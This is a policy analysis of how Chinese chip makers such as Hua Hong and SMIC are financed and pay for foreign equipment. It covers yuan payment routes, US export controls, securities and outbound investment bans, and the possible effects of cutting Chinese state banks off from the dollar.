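The factory depends on dollars much less than its dollar figures suggest. A company can state its capital in one currency and collect it in another. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Major Transactions in Relation to the JV Agreement, the JV Investment Agreement* (2023) specified that shareholders in the previous Wuxi factory, whose capital was also stated in dollars, would pay "in cash in the RMB equivalent" (RMB is another name for the yuan). One condition for the second and largest instalment, 60 percent of the money, was that Hua Hong first complete its yuan share sale in Shanghai.

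The new factory is probably funded the same way. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) describes the city's investor as a new 6 billion yuan company, and its $834 million share comes to about 5.6 billion yuan. The city seems to have given the company enough yuan to cover a contribution set in dollars.

The figures are most likely in dollars because Hua Hong is incorporated in Hong Kong and reports its results in dollars, and Chinese law lets companies with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong, register their capital in a foreign currency. Fixing the amounts in dollars also protects the factory if the yuan falls before an instalment is due, because the shareholders must pay in more yuan and the factory can still afford the same foreign machines. At 7 yuan to the dollar, for example, Wuxi would owe 5.84 billion yuan, about 210 million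 more than at 6.75.

News reports mix up yuan and dollars. Chen's account of Hua Hong's filing puts the company's starting capital at 6.68 million yuan, but National Business Daily's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) gives it as 6.68 million dollars. The US$2 billion in the headline of TrendForce's *China’s 2nd-largest Foundry Hua Hong Unveils US$2B Wuxi Expansion* (2026) is only the part that Hua Hong and its subsidiary are paying.

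### How much of the money goes abroad?

Hua Hong has not published a list of suppliers for the new factory, but the costs of its previous one are a starting point. That factory was to cost $6.7 billion. In May 2023, Hua Hong announced that the main construction contract was worth 8.28 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion at the time), or roughly 18 percent of the total. The contract covered the buildings, the power supply and some equipment. The land cost another 170 million yuan, less than half a percent of the total.

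The third factory needs less construction because Hua Hong will put new cleanrooms and power systems into buildings it already has in Wuxi, according to Securities Times' *半导体巨头，拟大手笔扩产* (2026). Machines should therefore make up more of the cost. If construction and other local expenses take 20 percent of the $6.95 billion, machines take the other 80 percent, or $5.56 billion. How much of that would go abroad depends on how many of the machines are Chinese.

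| Chinese share of machines, by value | Paid to foreign toolmakers ($ billion) | Share of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3.9 | 56 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.8 | 40 percent |
| 70 percent | 1.7 | 24 percent |

The middle row is the most plausible. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that officials were telling chip makers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. This is easier for older processes. An advanced factory would probably need to buy a larger share abroad, because Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in the machines it uses.

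The estimate should also count the foreign parts in Chinese machines. If they make up a fifth of each machine's value, another $560 million would go abroad, raising the foreign share of the project's spending to about 48 percent. A factory funded entirely by Chinese shareholders and banks could therefore still have to spend nearly half its money, directly or indirectly, on foreign goods.

### Paying in dollars

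Hua Hong's factory company can buy an American machine even if it holds no dollars. It can take the purchase contract to its bank and exchange yuan for dollars. The bank gets those dollars from other customers, such as a furniture exporter that has sold goods in the United States and wants yuan to pay its workers.

China has plenty of dollars for this. Its entire equipment bill for 2025, including Chinese-made machines, was about 1.3 percent of export earnings. The central bank also holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so it could sell dollars to the banks if exports collapsed.

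But if the United States froze Hua Hong's assets, the company could not make payments through New York, no matter how many dollars were available. China's reserves could also be frozen, since much of the money is in American and European securities. In 2022 the United States and its allies immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's reserves.

Hua Hong could ask a trading company in Hong Kong to buy the machine with its own dollars and resell it for yuan. This might work for a standard pump, but it is a poor way to buy a lithography machine, because the maker's engineers install it and would see where it had gone. The trading company would also risk sanctions itself.

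### Paying in euros and yen

Some of the most important suppliers do not usually charge in dollars. ASML makes most of its sales in euros, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron normally charges yen for its exports. A bank in Shanghai can keep euros at a bank in Frankfurt, which pays ASML's bank through the settlement system of Europe's central banks, so no American bank has to take part.

A freeze by the United States alone would not stop such a payment in transit. The Frankfurt bank might still refuse it to protect its own access to dollars.

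Europe and Japan could also close these routes. In *Retaliation and resistance*, a study of a possible crisis over Taiwan, Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024) expect China to try to divide the G7, and judge that it could get around sanctions more easily if the United States acted alone. Paying in euros or yen would protect China from US sanctions only as long as Europe and Japan did not join them. They might well join if China had broken an AI agreement that they had signed.

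### Paying in yuan through CIPS

Yuan payments depend least on foreign governments. Suppose a Japanese toolmaker agrees to take 135 million yuan instead of $20 million for a machine it is selling to a chip maker in Shanghai. The buyer's bank debits the buyer's account and sends an instruction through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system. CIPS moves the money to another member bank, perhaps the Chinese subsidiary of the toolmaker's Japanese bank, which credits the toolmaker. The two banks settle in money held at the People's Bank of China.

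The toolmaker can use some of its new yuan deposit to pay its service engineers in China and buy Chinese parts. A company with large Chinese operations may welcome the yuan, but one with all its staff in Japan has to sell them for yen, and it bears the exchange-rate risk until it does. Its bank may convert the yuan to yen through dollars, because the dollar markets are larger, and the transaction could then pass through New York after all.

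CIPS has more than enough capacity to handle the payments of China's chip industry. According to the People's Bank of China, it processed 175.5 trillion yuan in 2024, about 43 percent more than the year before and around 700 billion yuan per working day. The industry's whole equipment bill for 2025, about 333 billion yuan, would be less than half of one day's payments.

The CIPS total covers payments for bonds, currency deals and other financial business as well as trade. CIPS handles roughly $100 billion a day, compared with about $1.8 trillion for CHIPS, its dollar counterpart.

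CIPS still depends partly on SWIFT. Banks that participate directly can send messages over CIPS's own lines. Most foreign banks participate indirectly, through a direct participant that they often contact over SWIFT. According to an estimate that circulated in 2022, about 80 percent of CIPS payments involved SWIFT messages. The share may have fallen since, as more banks have joined directly.

This dependence on SWIFT is inconvenient for China, but China can work around it. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative bound by European law, and it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian ones in 2022. If it disconnected a large Chinese bank, the yuan would still be at the People's Bank of China, and CIPS could still move it. A foreign bank would need another way to send and receive instructions. It could arrange this for important customers, but doing so for thousands would take time.

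Wright and colleagues expect yuan networks to help China keep some trade and finance going under severe sanctions, and they report that designers of a growing number of payment projects have that possibility in mind. They do not expect the networks ever to replace the dollar system. Their expectation that some trade could continue seems right for chip equipment, since the industry has few suppliers and payments are large and infrequent. A few dozen willing companies and their banks would be enough to keep that trade going.

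### A blocked payment is different from a refused sale

A yuan payment system helps a supplier that wants to sell but cannot receive the money, though it does much less if the supplier is afraid to sell. The table shows how different American measures affect an order from a Chinese fab.

| American measure | Payment in dollars | Payment in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on the fab, with no threat to a foreign supplier | American banks stop it | The sale can go ahead |
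| Freeze on the fab, with an American supplier | The sale is illegal | The sale is illegal |
| Freeze on the fab, with a credible threat of secondary sanctions | American banks stop it | The money could arrive, but the supplier will probably refuse the order |
| Export control on the machine | The supplier may not ship | The supplier may not ship |

CIPS changes the result only in the first row. In the second and fourth, American law forbids the sale itself. The third depends on business judgement, and suppliers will reach different conclusions.

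A Japanese company might make a $10 million profit on an order but lose $1 billion of other business if Washington put it on the SDN List. It should refuse the order if it thinks the chance of being listed is above 1 percent. A small Malaysian parts maker with the same profit at stake but only $20 million to lose could accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Secondary sanctions therefore work best against the large international companies that make the most advanced machines. China would find it easier to keep buying from small regional firms, which mostly sell things it can get elsewhere.

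Paying in yuan can reduce the risk somewhat, because no American bank sees the payment and reports it. If that cut the Japanese company's chance of being listed from 2 percent to half a percent, the company might take the order. Yuan payment would help more with a box of valves than with a large machine, which can also be traced through customs records, installation visits and requests for parts.

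The argument for yuan payments is stronger over a longer period. The more often a supplier takes yuan in normal times, the less it has to change in a crisis, because it already has the accounts and banking arrangements and may have costs in China to pay in yuan. A supplier that earns a large part of its income in China also has more to lose by leaving. But taking yuan does not reduce its ties to the United States.

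### Export controls already forbid many of the sales

American export controls usually block sales of advanced chips to China before payment becomes an issue. The December 2024 rules covered high-bandwidth memory from HBM2E upwards, including the memory Samsung had been supplying for Huawei's Ascend 910B. They also added 140 companies to the Entity List, among them almost every prominent Chinese toolmaker.

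Under one of the Commerce Department's foreign direct product rules, the United States claims control over some foreign goods if their makers used American technology. This can include a machine made in Japan or South Korea. A further provision covers listed kinds of equipment that contain even a single American chip, or that come from a plant with major equipment containing one. Because modern machines contain many chips, few suppliers can be sure that the rules don't cover their products.

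Sixteen entities close to Huawei and SMIC face the widest restrictions, which cover more kinds of equipment as well as components and accessories. Suppliers therefore need permission to sell them many of the spare parts that keep older machines running. The Commerce Department will probably refuse permission for sales to several SMIC companies.

Washington exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands, and used the threat that it could apply American rules directly to those that did not. South Korean and Singaporean companies needed American licences until their governments adopted similar controls. Rhodium Group thought the approach needed such cooperation to succeed, and noted that earlier controls had led China to stockpile machines and speed up its own programme.

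Fear of violating export controls can also keep suppliers from making legal sales. A company has to watch for signs that a machine is going to an advanced fab, such as a physical connection between an ordinary factory and an advanced one next door. If it learns that a customer is using its equipment for advanced chips, it must report this within one business day. Rhodium Group expected some suppliers to do less business with certain Chinese customers out of caution. Paying in yuan does not remove that fear, because suppliers are worried about where their equipment goes.

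### Renting foreign accelerators

Chinese companies have avoided some of the controls on AI chips by renting the chips in other countries. An engineer in Hangzhou can train a model over the internet on Nvidia accelerators in Malaysia, so no chip has to enter China.

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, which also restricts chip exports to Malaysia, caps the computing power a data centre can supply to China. According to CNFOL, the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, for a single data centre or a group of related ones.

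The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 does 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to 15,832 units, so 12 million units is equal to about 758 H200s.

This is very small beside a leading American laboratory's cluster, but it matters for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Running 16-bit calculations at a fifth of their theoretical speed, 750 H200s would reach that limit in about 78 days. The American rule makes it hard to train the largest models abroad, but it would not be enough to enforce a limit that low.

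Paying the Malaysian data centre in yuan would not raise the cap. The operator needs American permission to buy its next shipment of Nvidia chips, and it could lose that permission if it sold too much computing power to one Chinese customer. As with chipmaking machines, Washington's power over the operator comes from the goods the operator needs.

### What would a financial sanction add?

A freeze backed by secondary sanctions would add fairly little to the supply problems of Huawei and SMIC's advanced fabs, because export controls already cover their most important foreign purchases. It would mainly extend restrictions to ordinary goods and services that no control list names. Its only effect on smuggled HBM would be to make banking harder for the middlemen.

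A freeze would affect a company like Hua Hong much more, because export controls leave it more freedom to buy. The December 2024 rules made it easier for companies to sell equipment for older chips, in return for more reporting. Hua Hong can therefore probably buy many foreign machines legally for its new Wuxi factory, perhaps $2.8 billion worth. If OFAC froze Hua Hong's assets, the 50 Percent Rule would extend the freeze to the factory company, since Hua Hong and its subsidiary own 51 percent of it. American toolmakers would have to stop deliveries at once, and Japanese and European ones would have to decide whether the order was worth the risk.

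The effect of a freeze would depend heavily on its timing. In early 2027 Hua Hong may still be waiting for many of its machines, and it could have paid deposits to suppliers that can no longer deliver. By 2028 most of the machines should be in place, and a freeze would mainly affect parts, materials and servicing. The factory could keep running on its stocks for a while, which would give Chinese suppliers time to copy some of the missing items.

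A new financial sanction would most affect factories that make older chips, not those that make AI accelerators. It could still slow data-centre construction if power-management chips became scarce, but it would also hurt makers of cars and household appliances. For accelerators, the United States has already used most of its power over foreign suppliers through export controls, which China cannot avoid by paying in another currency.

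## What have US financial measures done to Chinese chip and AI firms so far?

The United States has so far used its milder financial tools on Chinese chip makers, banning Americans from buying shares in some listed companies and restricting their investment in private ones. The share ban seems to have barely harmed SMIC, the best-documented case. SMIC spent more than four times as much on factories and equipment in 2025 as in 2019, the last full year before the ban. The export controls that followed two weeks after the ban did more damage. The effect on start-ups is harder to judge because foreign investors already had other reasons to leave.

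### How the securities ban came into force

President Trump signed the first order on 12 November 2020, according to LexBlog's *Biden EO Bans Chinese Military Companies Securities Trading* (2021). It covered companies the Defense Department had designated as linked to the Chinese military, and the department added SMIC on 3 December. MSCI (2020), which compiles indexes that many investment funds copy, announced it would delete SMIC and nine other securities after trading on 5 January 2021. The ten made up 0.28 percent of its emerging-markets index, so a $10 billion fund copying that index had about $28 million of shares to sell.

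President Biden replaced the order on 3 June 2021 with a new ban that covered bonds as well as shares. Cleary Gottlieb's *Biden Administration Overhauls Chinese Securities Investment Restrictions* (2021) explains that Americans could keep buying until 2 August 2021 and had until 3 June 2022 to sell what they owned. After that, they could not sell their remaining holdings, according to Torres Trade Law's *CMIC Divestment Period Ends*.

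By then SMIC had moved most of its fundraising to China. It left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019 after 15 years and raised $7.57 billion in Shanghai in July 2020, according to The Register's *Let the chips fall where they may*. Americans could still trade certificates representing its Hong Kong shares until SMIC ended that programme in March 2021.

### SMIC before and after the ban

SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) warned that the company might no longer be able to obtain American investment and that its financing channels were limited, but SMIC's spending shows no sign of a lasting shortage of funds.

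| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 60 |
| 2020 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 136 |
| 2021 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 83 |
| 2022 | 7.3 | 6.35 | 87 |
| 2025 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 87 |

The figures for 2019 to 2022 come from SMIC, except for 2021 capital spending, which comes from Pan (2022). The 2025 capital spending figure comes from TrendForce, and the 2025 revenue figure is based on a broker's growth forecast. Capital spending figures for the first two years count cash payments, while the later ones use SMIC's own measure, so small differences mean little.

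SMIC's spending fell by about 15 percent in 2021, the first full year of the ban, but the company was not short of money. It had raised a net $12.7 billion from shareholders and lenders in 2020, nine times as much as in 2019. At the end of 2022 it still held $18.7 billion in cash and deposits against $8.7 billion of debt, according to SMIC (2023). Loans made up 92 percent of that debt and bonds only 7 percent, so losing American bond buyers had little effect.

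This makes SMIC an easy case for the argument that yuan finance defeats financial pressure. The ban came four months after one of the largest share sales in the company's history. If Washington had acted in early 2019, while SMIC's shares still traded in New York and Shanghai's technology exchange had not yet opened, the company might have had to cut its plans or ask the state for much more money.

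SMIC's business generated $3.2 billion of cash in 2025, according to Quartr's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International (981) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, well under half of what the company spent on expansion. It raised another $2.7 billion from outside, almost twice the 2019 amount, and spent some of its savings. ifeng reported that SMIC's net debt rose in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC can evidently still raise billions of dollars a year without American investors, but it depends more on lenders than it did in 2022.

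### Did the ban lower the share price?

SMIC's shares fell by more than 5 percent on 16 December 2020, after MSCI announced the deletions. But NBC Philadelphia (2020) reported that SMIC had also just learned that its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, intended to resign. Shares in the other companies on MSCI's list, which were not losing a chief executive, barely moved, according to BloombergQuint's *MSCI Is Third Index Giant to Cull Chinese Stocks Banned by U.S*. Traders quoted there said everyone had expected the announcement. Most of SMIC's fall that day was therefore probably due to Liang's planned resignation.

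Index deletion hurt the state phone companies' shares more. In January 2021 China Mobile's shares fell 6 percent in a morning, China Telecom's and China Unicom's fell 8 percent, and the three companies lost about $10 billion in value, according to The Business Standard's *MSCI, FTSE Russell drop Chinese telcos, shares lose $10 billion in value*. Their shareholders bore the loss. A lower share price costs a company money only when it sells new shares, and then the cost is modest. To raise $5 billion at a price 5 percent lower, a company has to issue about 5 percent more shares.

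Over the longer run, SMIC's share price has followed the market's enthusiasm for Chinese chips. The company sold its Shanghai shares for about 27 yuan each in July 2020, and they closed their first day at about 83. On 12 November 2026 they stood at 111.72 yuan, which valued the company at 956.6 billion yuan (Wen, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). The shares had lost about 13 percent in each of September and October, then gained 15 percent in the first twelve days of November. Swings of that size would make it hard to detect any discount caused by the absence of American buyers.

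### Who owns SMIC now?

No public record seems to show who bought the shares that Americans sold. At the end of 2020 the largest shareholders were a state telecoms equipment group with 12.1 percent and the Big Fund with 8.07 percent. The Big Fund had held almost 16 percent before the Shanghai offering, so it did not rescue the share price by buying heavily when the ban arrived. (It later became the third-largest shareholder through the share swap of June 2026.)

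Small Chinese investors have supplied much of the demand. SMIC had about 277,000 registered shareholders at the end of September 2026, and all but 9,488 of them held Shanghai shares. The 9,488 figure understates the number of Hong Kong investors, because brokers there hold many customers' shares under one name.

China's own rules also kept most foreigners out of SMIC's Shanghai shares. SMIC is registered in the Cayman Islands, and only companies registered in mainland China qualify for the trading link with Hong Kong, as Caixin Global's *SMIC Plunges in Shanghai as Regulator Removes It From Stock Connect Index* (2021) explains. A European pension fund that wanted SMIC shares would normally have to buy them in Hong Kong.

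Investors from other countries still own many Chinese shares. Global Times' *Foreign investors' holdings of Chinese A-shares hit record high in first half* (2026) reports that foreigners owned a record of more than 4 trillion yuan of mainland shares in the first half of 2026, and that South Koreans were buying funds that track Chinese chip companies. The American ban applies only to Americans, so it transfers ownership to other investors unless allied governments copy it.

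### Separating the ban from the export controls

The Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List on 18 December 2020, 15 days after the Defense Department's designation. No statistical comparison can separate the effects of two measures imposed so close together, but the effects should differ in kind. A company short of investors cancels projects or pays more to raise money. A company held back by export controls may have plenty of money but have to wait for machines.

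SMIC's problems look like the second kind. In February 2023 it postponed mass production at a new Beijing factory by one to two quarters because essential equipment was late, even though its cash and deposits were more than twice its debt. Its chairman had also blamed the Entity List and similar restrictions for forcing it to change its customers and product mix in 2020, at extra cost.

Export controls alone were enough to severely harm Huawei, a rich company that a securities ban could hardly affect because the public cannot buy its shares. Its revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, after Washington had cut off its supply of advanced chips, according to CSIS. In early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

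SMIC escaped harm on that scale partly because the controls on it had large gaps. According to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. They were worth nearly $42 billion, more than ten times SMIC's 2020 revenue. It is therefore hard to judge from SMIC's growth how it would have coped if Washington had refused those licences or frozen its dollar payments. The growth is good evidence only that losing American shareholders did not hold the company back.

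### The outbound investment rules in late 2026

The limits on American investment in private Chinese companies came later. President Biden ordered them on 9 August 2023, the Treasury published the rules in November 2024, and they have been in force since 2 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that officials do not review deals one by one as they do for foreign purchases of American companies. Investors have to work out for themselves how the rules apply, and the Treasury can force them to sell if they get this wrong.

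On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing its outbound investment rules under the COINS Act. The current rules judge an AI company by what its system is for and how much computing went into training it. The new ones would ban American investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the definition is wide enough to include humanoid robots and driverless cars. The ban would also cover high-bandwidth memory and some optical parts for AI data centres, and investors in almost any other kind of chip would have to notify the Treasury. The public can comment until 7 December.

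Two exemptions would limit the proposed rule's effect. It covers only investments above $50,000 and leaves out many purely financial ones, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). An American fund could be barred from investing in a Shanghai chip designer while the company is private, but allowed to buy its shares after it lists, unless the company is under the separate securities ban. The state investors who took the early risk could then sell some of their shares to Americans.

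The Treasury does not restrict passive investments like these because it is most concerned about investors who bring help as well as money, and a fund that owns 0.1 percent of a listed company rarely advises its managers. But a chip maker can spend the proceeds of a share sale on machines whether or not the buyers give advice. Some members of Congress have wanted to restrict these investments too.

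### Have the rules driven out foreign venture capital?

American investors used to be important to Chinese AI companies. Researchers at Georgetown University found that American investors took part in deals worth $40.2 billion between 2015 and 2021, about 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised. That total includes money from other investors in the same deals, so the American contribution was smaller.

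There is much less data for the period since 2025. The US Treasury received about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Even if these deals averaged $20 million, they would total only about $2 billion, whereas CVSource counted about $49 billion of investment in Chinese chip companies in the first nine months of 2026 alone. The notifications leave out deals that the rules banned or exempted, and deals that investors dropped to avoid the trouble, so they don't measure how much investment the rules prevented.

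Much of foreign investors' retreat probably came before the US rules. In July 2021 China's internet regulator began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its New York listing, and Didi left the exchange the following year. Foreign funds had counted on such listings to sell their shares, so the case made Chinese start-ups riskier investments. American interest rates then rose from almost zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023, which drew money away from risky companies everywhere. China's property slump and weak consumer spending also reduced expected profits.

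Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American venture firms in China, announced in June 2023, two months before Biden's order, that its Chinese business would become a separate company. Washington had discussed restrictions for years, however, and investors who expected a ban had good reason to leave early. The written rules therefore could not have started the withdrawal, but fear of them may have.

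### Did state money replace it?

Yue puts government funds' share of investment in unlisted companies at more than 80 percent. This shows how dominant the state has become, but it does not prove that the state replaced the investment that others withdrew. For example, if state funds keep investing 60 billion yuan a year while everyone else cuts back from 40 billion to 15 billion, the state's share rises from 60 to 80 percent, but these companies receive a quarter less money overall.

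Chinese money does seem to have replaced US investment in chips. Investment in the industry was still growing in 2026, and much of the new money was Chinese. Companies contribute as well as the state. CXMT, Alibaba and AMEC together supplied 48 percent of the June 2026 chip fund that Cao described.

Funding from cities and banks is less certain for AI software firms, because they offer fewer factory jobs and less collateral. But DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI laboratory, never needed American venture capital. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early models from trading profits.

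Biden's order referred to "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investments. An experienced Silicon Valley investment firm can introduce a founder to customers abroad, recruit an engineer from Nvidia, persuade other funds to invest and prepare the company for a listing in New York. It also has to return money to its own investors, usually within about ten years, so it has reason to replace a weak manager or stop funding a failing product.

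State funds can replace some of this help. A city can introduce a chip designer to local data centres, and the Big Fund has stakes in the factories and toolmakers that a young company needs. Listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong have largely replaced those in New York. An AI chip designer whose customers are all in China may even prefer a state investor with connections at SMIC to an American one with connections at Google.

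Financial discipline is harder to replace. Guidance-fund managers have reason to keep rescuing companies they have backed, because admitting a loss could hurt their careers. Alibaba and other corporate investors may do better, since they understand the technology and are risking their own money.

State funds are also a poor substitute for American investment when a company wants to sell abroad. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by the American firm Benchmark in the AI start-up Manus after Manus moved its legal home from China to Singapore. Under the proposed rules, the Treasury would consider where a company does most of its business as well as where it is headquartered. Chinese founders who want American money would then have to move their staff and operations abroad, and China would lose some of the companies most able to compete internationally.

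### Do American measures speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Many critics argue that sanctions encourage China to make what it can no longer buy. If so, Chinese spending should rise after American measures, and Chinese customers should switch to domestic suppliers. The usual reply is that Beijing had decided on self-reliance long before the measures. The dates support parts of both arguments.

| Year | Chinese step | American measure |
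|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Big Fund phase I | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that includes chips | |
| 2018 | | Export controls on the telecoms company ZTE |
| 2019 | Big Fund phase II; SMIC leaves New York | Huawei joins the Entity List |
| 2020 | SMIC lists in Shanghai | Securities ban; SMIC joins the Entity List |
| 2022 | | Broad controls on advanced chips and equipment |
| 2023 | New self-reliance programme led by Huawei | Outbound investment order |
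| 2024 | Big Fund phase III | Outbound investment rules published |

Beijing created the Big Fund and set ambitious targets for domestic chips before any measure in the right-hand column, so American pressure cannot have caused the original decision. But even with these policies in place, a Chinese phone maker before 2018 had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve, because it could usually buy a better foreign chip.

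Export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American products. By May 2021, the memory maker YMTC had had more than 800 people working full-time for two years to remove them from its supply chain, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites. YMTC began this work well before Washington put the company itself on the Entity List. After Huawei was added to the list in 2019, it began replacing American chips with its own designs so quickly that American suppliers lost sales they could still legally have made.

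SMIC also gets a larger share of its revenue from Chinese customers than it used to. Companies from mainland China and Hong Kong brought in 63.5 percent in 2020, and Chinese customers accounted for 90.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma. The chip boom explains some of this shift, since demand grew especially fast in China.

The industry observers Ma quotes go further and call the switch to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Ma writes for a state newspaper that has an interest in presenting the controls as futile. The claim also weakens the case against further sanctions, because if the switch will happen anyway, sanctions can do little to speed it up.

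The controls have also slowed Chinese chipmakers. YMTC had to give up a more advanced memory chip, at least for a time, after the 2022 restrictions, and SMIC's Beijing factory opened late. Chinese companies may be trying harder because of the controls and still be making fewer advanced chips than they would have without them.

There is much less evidence that the financial measures had a similar effect. SMIC had already left New York and listed in Shanghai before the securities ban, and the third phase of the Big Fund came after both the 2022 export controls and the outbound order. A ban on American shareholders also gives a Chinese phone maker no reason to change its chip supplier, because the phone maker can still buy foreign chips. The outbound rules may push more start-ups towards state funds, but a change of ownership doesn't necessarily help them replace foreign products.

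## Would Washington cut off the state banks, and what would follow?

Washington probably would not cut a large Chinese state bank off from the dollar over a data-centre programme, because the damage would spread through world trade. But the threat can still interrupt loans made in yuan. In spring 2026 China's bank regulator told the country's largest banks to pause new yuan lending to five oil refiners under American sanctions, although Washington had not punished any of those banks. Whether the regulator would also pause loans to a chip maker or a data centre depends largely on how much Beijing wanted the project.

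### What the banks have in foreign currency

Chinese banks held $1.5 trillion of cross-border assets at the end of 2022. That is about 10 trillion yuan, less than 4 percent of their outstanding yuan loans in September 2026. They also do foreign-currency business at home. At the end of 2024, banks in China held about $850 billion of foreign-currency deposits and had lent about $540 billion in foreign currency, according to central bank figures. These totals cover the whole banking system, but the largest state banks do most of this business. Bank of China, for decades the country's specialist foreign-exchange bank, is the most international of them.

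The banks owe much more foreign currency to Chinese customers than to banks in the G7 countries, whose claims on them were $112 billion in 2022. A cut-off would therefore trap Chinese companies' money first.

Suppose a furniture exporter has $5 million on deposit at ICBC, which keeps matching dollars at an American bank. If OFAC put ICBC on the SDN List, the American bank would have to freeze those dollars. ICBC would still owe the exporter $5 million, but could not send it anywhere. ICBC could offer yuan instead, which the exporter could use to pay wages in Guangdong. But if the exporter owed the money to a timber company in Brazil, it would have to find another $5 million and a different bank to send it.

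A ban on correspondent accounts is milder. American banks would close ICBC's accounts and return the balance, so ICBC would keep its money but could no longer clear dollar payments through New York.

### How the damage could reach a yuan loan

Neither measure would take away the yuan deposits that fund a state bank's loan to a data centre. If frightened customers withdrew those deposits, the People's Bank of China could lend the bank as much yuan as it needed. It could also supply dollars from its reserves through another bank, unless the United States had frozen the reserves too.

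Losses abroad could reduce a bank's lending at home by using up its capital. Suppose a bank has $150 billion of foreign assets and loses 5 percent of their value in a rushed sale. The loss is $7.5 billion, or about 51 billion yuan. If the bank must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its loans, that much capital supports about 510 billion yuan of lending. The government could replace the lost capital, though. The Finance Ministry plans to issue 300 billion yuan of special bonds for state financial companies, almost six times the loss.

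Freezing all $150 billion would tie up about 1 trillion yuan. But the bank would keep legal title to the assets, and Chinese regulators could let it continue to value them in full. So even a severe cut-off would not force a large bank to stop lending in yuan. Its managers might still refuse a loan for fear of a cut-off, because they have a great deal to lose and can avoid the risk by turning one borrower away.

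### Bank of Kunlun

In July 2012 the US Treasury barred American banks from keeping accounts for Bank of Kunlun, a small lender controlled by China National Petroleum Corporation, because it had served Iranian banks under sanctions. They had ten days to close any existing accounts. Kunlun continued to operate in yuan, and already being under sanctions made it useful to Beijing. The Edge Singapore's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* reports that Beijing sent Iran-related transactions through Kunlun to protect China's most important banks.

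Kunlun had already lost its dollar accounts, so it had little reason to fear being cut off again. Its owner, CNPC, was still exposed because it did business all over the world. Washington did not sanction CNPC, and Kunlun went on handling Iranian payments for years. When President Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, even Kunlun stopped taking these payments for a time and then limited what it would handle, most likely out of concern for its parent.

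Independent Chinese refiners, known as teapots, often pay for Iranian oil in yuan through other small banks already under American sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *China vows to keep trading with Iran*. China's state-owned refiners largely gave up Iranian crude years ago. The sanctions therefore moved the trade to companies with less to lose. They also reduced it. Iranian oil sales to China fell to a two-year low in late 2025, after Washington began sanctioning teapots.

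### Russian payments after December 2023

On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. By then China and Russia did most of their trade in yuan and roubles, so few payments went through New York, but Chinese banks still restricted their Russian business. Early in 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional lender that many Russian importers used, told clients it was ending its Russian business. Large state banks asked for more documents, delayed payments or sent them back.

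China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier. Traders then found other routes, such as small banks near the border and intermediaries who charged a commission, and exports for the whole of 2024 were slightly higher than in 2023. Washington had disrupted yuan payments between two countries that both opposed its sanctions, without sanctioning a large Chinese bank, but the disruption lasted only months.

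Unlike the Kunlun and Russian cases, a loan from a Chinese bank to a Chinese data centre involves no foreign customer. Until 2026 there was little evidence that American threats could affect such a loan.

### The refiner whose yuan loans stopped

In April 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, the Treasury tried to cut off Iran's oil income. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two Chinese banks, which he did not name, had received warning letters. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States was willing to impose secondary sanctions if it could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts. Semafor's *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China’s ‘teapot’ refineries* reports that the Treasury also suggested that financial institutions raise the sanctions risk with their Chinese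 counterparts.

In late April OFAC blocked Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) Refinery, one of China's largest private refiners. Within about a week, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises China's banks, advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to Hengli and four other refiners. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the advice covered new yuan loans and that the banks were not to call in existing ones (Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026)).

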